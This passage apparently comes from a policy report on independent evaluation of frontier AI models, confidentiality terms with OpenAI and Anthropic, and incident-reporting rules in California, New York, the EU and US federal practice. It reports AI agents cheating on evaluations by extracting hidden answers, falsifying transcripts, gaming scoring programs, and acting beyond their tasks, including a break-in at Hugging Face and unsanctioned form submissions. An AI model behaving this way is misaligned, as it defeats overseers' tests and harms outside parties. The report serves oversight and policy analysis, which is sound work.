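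According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's terms, outside assessors can publish their work if they leave out sensitive details, and OpenAI reviews their drafts. This works for ordinary results but is less suited to emergencies. An evaluator who discovered before release that a model could help build a biological weapon might want to tell a government the same day. METR's published note on its June 2026 evaluation for OpenAI mentions no exception for such a case. An agreement could name an official whom the evaluator may warn immediately, while the developer is still reviewing the public report.

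### METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR, the best-documented example of an evaluator working under these terms, started informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had piloted evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments to give it access.

METR does not accept payment for evaluations, but companies give it free access to models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test a public model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release.

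In August 2025, OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access to GPT-5. METR could read the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

METR included a "note on independence" in its GPT-5 report to tell readers about OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

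The formal terms hardly changed over the following year. In November 2025, METR reported that it had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had "required review and approval" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR (2026) used the same wording for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

In a footnote to the June report, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. It also said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

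That candour helps readers distinguish what OpenAI did from what it could have done. An informal understanding protects an evaluator only as long as both sides choose to honour it. It would be hardest to maintain if METR found something that could stop a profitable release.

The June report also shows how much a conclusion can depend on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, using a 50% success rate where AISI uses 80%. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

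| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but readers could not check the reasoning without those scores.

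METR also wrote that it was reassured by OpenAI's ability to detect worrying behaviour, citing the company's extensive internal monitoring and its willingness to share incidents. It published this on 26 June, and the next day OpenAI's staff let a cyber test continue despite an alert. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. METR had warned that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule out that models were learning to evade the monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems. METR could assess the incidents OpenAI had told it about, but could not search for others.

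### Unfavourable findings about Anthropic

METR has had a different arrangement with Anthropic, in which it reads an unredacted copy of Anthropic's risk report and then publishes a review. METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version of the February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This gives readers some protection against a developer that hides an inconvenient fact by calling it a trade secret, because someone outside the company has seen the redacted material.

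METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in these reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research.

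METR's May review is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on, and METR continued to review Anthropic's reports in October and November. But revealing a dangerous capability is harder than criticising an argument, because it could delay a product or help attackers. The May review does not show that METR could have published such a finding.

### Secrecy inside an evaluator

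METR limits what its own staff can learn and say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's answers. They usually avoid naming the developer even when everyone in the conversation knows which one it is.

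Staff could also reveal confidential information indirectly. METR lists saying that it does not have access to one model as a possible slip, because this could help a listener work out which model it does have. It gives the same warning about betting on prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge. Except in official communications, it asks staff not to make sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to completing some task.

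These rules make leaks less likely, but they also let fewer people recognise an unexpected result. For example, a biologist at METR not assigned to an evaluation could not assess a strange answer unless the team gave them access.

### What AISI publishes and withholds

OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the two institutes. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown both institutes details of how their safeguards work, including documented vulnerabilities and the scores that classifiers assign to requests.

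AISI has published success rates, the number of attempts and important test conditions, such as token limits and whether safeguards were off. This is enough for readers to calculate the uncertainty in its results. After its July incident, it published an account of its mistakes but withheld the full transcripts and the names of those its agent had targeted.

As part of the British government, AISI can presumably tell officials about a danger without publishing it, one clear advantage over METR. This helps only the governments AISI chooses to tell, and the public cannot see how often it shares such warnings.

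### Reasons to keep results secret

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that work on dangerous-capability evaluations could cause unintended harm. Most directly, it could teach attackers. Criminals can learn what to try from a report that a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, and they may learn how from a description of the methods evaluators used to bring out the ability. For example, anyone who copied the scaffolding that helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit buffer overflows could get the same improvement.

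Publication can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and other design details from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

Even a report with no technical details may spur rivals to match the capability it reports, and they may cut back on testing to do so, as in the competition that Bova and colleagues simulated.

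Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed, but they failed. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information, but it counted both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

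Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret from developers, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how Google could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. In another trial, which used a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute. Such techniques are promising because they protect both the test and the model, and neither side has to rely entirely on the other's promises.

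### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of confidentiality is that developers may keep unfavourable results private. Suppose evaluators find something alarming in 20 of 100 evaluations, and developers block half of those 20 reports. The public then sees 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) are alarming, although the real rate was 20%.

There is no evidence that developers often block evaluators' reports. But outsiders would have trouble finding out, because an evaluator that follows rules like METR's will not confirm which unreleased models it is testing. If evaluators and developers announced each evaluation when it began, or soon after the model's release, people could at least notice that a report was missing.

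Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. Other evaluators cannot do this if the prompts, transcripts and tested checkpoint are all confidential. They could instead repeat a sensitive test at the developer's offices and publish only whether they got the same result.

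An evaluator who depends on a developer for access may soften a report without being asked. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The clearest evidence of this pressure comes from METR and Redwood, which admitted that fear of discouraging future investigations had affected their report on Hugging Face. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, which reduces one source of pressure, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

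Developers' own employees also face this pressure. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate to point evaluators towards a problem, and evaluators depend on such help to know what to ask for.

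### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each adding to the one before it, to make bargaining over access more precise.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without refusals | Also word probabilities, classifier responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also internal activations and full control over the method of fine-tuning |
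| Information | Topics covered in training, system prompt, list of safeguards, summary statements about internal tests | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

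Even AL1 includes more time than evaluators have often received, such as the one week they had with Claude Sonnet 4. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to AL1, judging by its list of what it could use. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could already provide AL2. In January they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

They suggest several ways to protect secrets at the deeper levels. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use selected tools through a software interface. It can give them temporary accounts that show only what each person needs, and record which files they open. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. It can also remove dangerous details that are not essential to the results, such as information about particular pathogens.

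More advanced techniques let evaluators run a computation on data they cannot see. These are still slow for large models, and some require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage the risks because other industries do. That argument is reasonable for trade secrets, which auditors and inspectors handle routinely, but less certain for dangerous capabilities, because a single leaked method could do lasting harm. These measures mainly control what information evaluators can take away, so developers and evaluators still have to agree on what evaluators can publish.

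### Evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, which covers what companies should publish to show that their chemical and biological tests are rigorous. In January 2026, a group led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance for audits.

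In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for working inside AI companies. More than 200 researchers have signed it, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. These conditions are sensible but not binding, so a developer that dislikes them can look for an evaluator willing to accept less.

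### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can study how the company trains, tests and uses its models. METR tried this on a small scale in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have editorial independence. At the end of the month, leading developers signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

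Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both companies disputed or qualified parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

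Anthropic's rule gives the most freedom to evaluators the company already knows. This may be a practical way to build trust, but a new evaluator is more likely to notice something Anthropic and its usual reviewers have overlooked. A right to comment would let Anthropic correct mistakes without giving it a veto.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The open letter warned against this kind of relationship. Faculty may do honest work, but Accenture would lose more than the evaluation contract if Anthropic were unhappy.

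METR is a more independent choice. By 16 October, Anthropic had announced that it would give a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security specialist called this the best news he had seen all week. Another, Jacob Krell, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He has a point, since the team will have to choose what to examine from an enormous number of documents and runs. But six people who can search for themselves may learn more than a larger group that has to request each file.

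OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their main terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope; the two also plan a second assessment, of monitoring |
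| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo has published the clearest rules on disclosure. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

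These terms are better than a simple right of approval because readers will know when something important is missing. They are weaker for information from employees. An employee's warning may be the only early evidence of a problem, and OpenAI can keep what the employee said private by refusing to confirm it, until Apollo finds other proof.

Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety policies. METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed. The three dismissed researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat from employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, developed with the evaluators' advice, so access may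 improve.

By December, both companies had agreements with credible evaluators, but only Anthropic had announced employee-level access. Apollo's four months would run until at least mid-March 2027.

Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is especially serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

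## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Transluce's contract can stop it from telling the public about an internal OpenAI model, but it does not cancel OpenAI's legal duties to inform a government. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents by set deadlines. Their rules on reporting test results are less strict and allow more time, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed test may not have to report it for months.

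### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's law, finalised in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can choose to sign a Code of Practice that gives the details.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
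|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Event that triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
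| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days for a first report and 60 days after resolution for a final one |
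| What stays confidential | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | Developers may redact the safety documents they publish | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

In California, four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
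- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

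Only the deception clause of this definition can apply before any harm occurs. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this definition to report the theft until someone was hurt, however dangerous the model. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader reporting rule. It would have covered a model acting on its own, without a user requesting it, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law's wording much closer to California's.

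The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, correctly lists the European Code's deadlines as 2 to 15 days for the first report, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Developers have 2 days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because a breach can spread while the developer is still writing its report.

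Each of these reporting deadlines runs from when the developer learns or decides that something has happened. They can't shorten the time before discovery, which was usually the longer part of the delay in 2026. The Code goes a little further than the American laws by requiring signatories to watch the press, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble and to give users a way to report it. That might have helped with the German wiki, which outsiders could see, but it would do little to uncover a break-in recorded only in a developer's own transcripts.

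California's penalty is also small. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

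### Test results with no victim

If a developer discovers in a closed test that its new model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, but the model has not hurt or deceived anyone, the discovery would not be an incident under any of the three laws. AISI's Zero Energy result would not be an incident either, because the OpenAI models attacked only a simulated network, and did so on AISI's instructions.

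California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model. The summary must include the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule".

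The timing of quarterly summaries matters when a model gains abilities suddenly. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it 42 days later. If summaries fall due on dates unrelated to such discoveries, the chance that one was due in those 42 days is only about 46%. A summary might also leave out the finding, because an ability to help outsiders build weapons is mainly a danger once outsiders can use the model. A developer could reasonably conclude that such an ability has little bearing on the risk from internal use.

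In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code gives the AI Office a report on each model, including its evaluations, by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk. European officials can therefore learn that a powerful model exists well before they learn what it can do. If the developer never places the model on the market, the deadline for the report does not apply.

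New York's law also treats testing and incident reporting as separate duties. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, list testing procedures, audits and safety protocols among its requirements. They criticise the law for using computing power to decide which models it covers, because a smaller model can be dangerous if it has enough autonomy and the right tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model might have no duty to report anything.

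California's SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report directly to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to wait for an incident, and the developer may not forbid such disclosures by contract or punish employees for making them. This is probably the quickest legal route for reporting a dangerous capability, but employees are not required to use it. An evaluator at METR does not work for OpenAI, so this provision would not release them from a non-disclosure agreement.

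Some companies have also made voluntary reporting commitments. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed their policies, Anthropic had committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google's wording is especially loose, since the company need not disclose a capability if it believes it has mitigated the risk.

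### How the laws applied to Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first prominent test of these laws. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

The incident does not appear to meet the statute's thresholds for harm. The clauses on loss of control and stolen weights require death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion. The incident was not exempt because the models were running inside OpenAI. California's reporting form includes a question about internal use, so the law covers such incidents when the harm is great enough.

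The deception clause is harder to judge. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and hundreds worked on ways to fool the scoring program. The exception for tests does not clearly apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, which is arguably neither a control nor a monitoring system. The state would also have had to find that their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but a state that read "controls or monitoring" more broadly could have reached the opposite conclusion under the same law.

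California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement, so a different conclusion would not have brought the news out sooner. The report would have needed little detail, since the form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The state can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no duty to share the lessons with other developers. The public will get an annual summary without names, starting in 2027.

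GovAI says OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. If this was a formal report under the Code, it was due by 25 July, under the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI would also have had to send updates every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and then a final report. The Code requires much more than California would have. Signatories have to describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective measures, and keep their records for at least five years.

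But the notice did not trigger an outside investigation. GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. METR and Redwood investigated only because OpenAI invited them. Officials in Brussels may have received a fuller account, but other developers had no right to see it.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act itself obliged OpenAI to report. The Act generally exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. In its July statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI described one of the models involved as prerelease. A less cooperative developer could have argued that the exemption covered that model.

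New York's law was not yet in force. Under its original wording, the attack could well have counted, because the agents acted far outside their task and OpenAI's controls failed. Under the amended wording, the same argument about deception would probably arise as in California.

### Whether developers should have to report near misses

GovAI wants governments to close this gap by requiring developers to report near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, and show that they had fixed what went wrong. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

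In May, the Frontier Model Forum had argued for a much narrower duty, partly because it fears that broad rules would overwhelm authorities with minor cases. It adds that companies will share fewer worrying results with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty. It also expects companies to interpret a vague definition differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. The Forum further warns that an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives, and that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports because the company does not yet know the cause.

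The risk of swamping authorities depends heavily on which incidents must be reported, as Anthropic's search of its old transcripts shows. The initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the full review found four serious break-ins. A duty to report every suspicious sign would have overwhelmed an authority, while a duty to report each time an agent entered an outsider's system without permission would have produced four reports.

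A rule that requires a report only after serious harm has the opposite problem. If, hypothetically, one control failure in 20 led to harm that the law covers, an average of 19 failures would go unreported before the authority received its first report. By then the developer might have had many chances to fix the fault, but its competitors would have had no chance to fix it in their own models.

The Forum's concern about voluntary sharing deserves more weight, because a company that has to report whatever it finds may decide to look less carefully. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts though no law required it to. If each discovery had exposed it to a penalty, its lawyers might have advised a smaller search.

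A duty to report near misses need not destroy voluntary reporting, provided the duty covers a short list of recognisable events. US aviation rules require airlines to report certain serious events, such as a fire in flight or the failure of a flight control system, even when nobody is hurt. NASA's confidential system still receives more than 100,000 voluntary reports a year. The same might not happen in AI, where anonymity is harder to protect.

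OpenAI's silence about the German wiki and Google's about Gemini's break-ins have also weakened the case for keeping the reporting of near misses voluntary. The companies may have told one another more than they told the public, as the Forum's sharing agreement allows, but most governments and the owners of other websites are not parties to that agreement.

Safe harbours could make a reporting duty easier for companies to accept. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. However, liability protection could let a company report an incident to escape the consequences. A narrower protection would keep the report itself out of court but leave victims free to use the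 underlying logs and transcripts. GovAI is right to call for a pilot, since nobody yet knows how much protection developers need before they become more candid.

GovAI argues persuasively that near misses should be reportable, but the law should define them tightly, as the Forum argues. "Near miss" alone is too vague, because a company could apply it to almost everything or almost nothing. The law might start by listing cases in which an agent enters an outside system without permission, takes administrator control of its developer's infrastructure, or disables the systems that monitor it. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, so any list would need regular revision.

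Even this broader duty would not cover the imaginary model that can help make a biological weapon, because nothing has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, when a model answers questions correctly in a closed test. To learn about such a model promptly, a government has to require developers to report the evaluation result.

### US federal practice

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. For most models, the initial threshold was 10^26 training operations, which California later adopted. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It would often have learned of test results late, but companies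 would have had to report them even if no one had been hurt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

Federal policy in the autumn of 2026 instead began with incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported that its models had acted on government websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but named no means of checking compliance. Because the demand was made in a statement to a news organisation, not a regulation, its force came mainly from companies' wish to stay on good terms with the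 White House.

Officials then began designing a more permanent arrangement. The task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting. It has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so they are due in the first half of February 2027.

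Clayton's deputy Scott Kupor suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. Every arrangement in the table depends on the developer to recognise an incident and describe it honestly, a weakness that Kupor's proposal would address.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

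The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. Besides hacking, the definition can include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders or the movement of physical machinery.

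By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was clearly a control incident, as were the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests. Anthropic's 20 visa applications probably qualify too, since the model was supposed to work on a practice form. The false tip to Philadelphia police is harder to classify, because Anthropic had asked the model to perform tasks on real web pages and had not told it to avoid forms. Zero Energy and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview do not qualify.

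The incident practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend that companies share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend preserving evidence and checking that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting an agent. OpenAI might have avoided much trouble by doing this in early July, when it resumed its cyber tests two days after finding an intruder on its server. The practices are voluntary and create no new legal deadline.

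NIST plans to update its main guidance on incident response and study what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A common format would make reports from different companies comparable, which is one of the Frontier Model Forum's goals.

Some outsiders would prefer legislation. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the summer's testing failures on faulty test environments that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Thallam argues that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Congress could impose penalties and protect companies that report, which a task force can't do by issuing a statement.

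The federal process was still unfinished in early December. Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a task force meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Attendees also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, which could make them more cautious about sharing it at a time when the government wanted more openness.

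On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed September's White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. It lists no milestone for creating a process to report incidents to the government. Three days earlier, Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) observed that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

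What Michael's team produces could also change how companies comply in California. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then meet its California duty by reporting to the federal government. One that chose this option but failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law, even if the standard was only guidance.

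## Sharing findings among developers and among governments

None of the reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union requires a developer to warn its competitors about a dangerous capability. The main arrangement for doing so is a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025 by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments have their own arrangements, but most deal with testing methods or incidents, so a government may never learn of a capability found in a closed test in another country.

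### What the Forum's members agreed to share

The Forum had already tried out some informal warnings. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic published, and about OpenAI's reports on threats. The agreement covers three categories:

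- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would belong in the third category.

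The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety and security. A company may use a rival's information to design tests, improve its safeguards and monitoring, find flaws in its own systems or prepare for incidents. It may also create training data from it, but only to fix known safety gaps. The Forum argues that this narrow scope keeps the exchange useful to the engineers who work on these risks.

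The limits on use probably work better for jailbreaks than for capabilities. A company can keep a jailbreak within its safety team, but once its staff hear about a rival's new capability, no contract can stop that news from influencing what they try next.

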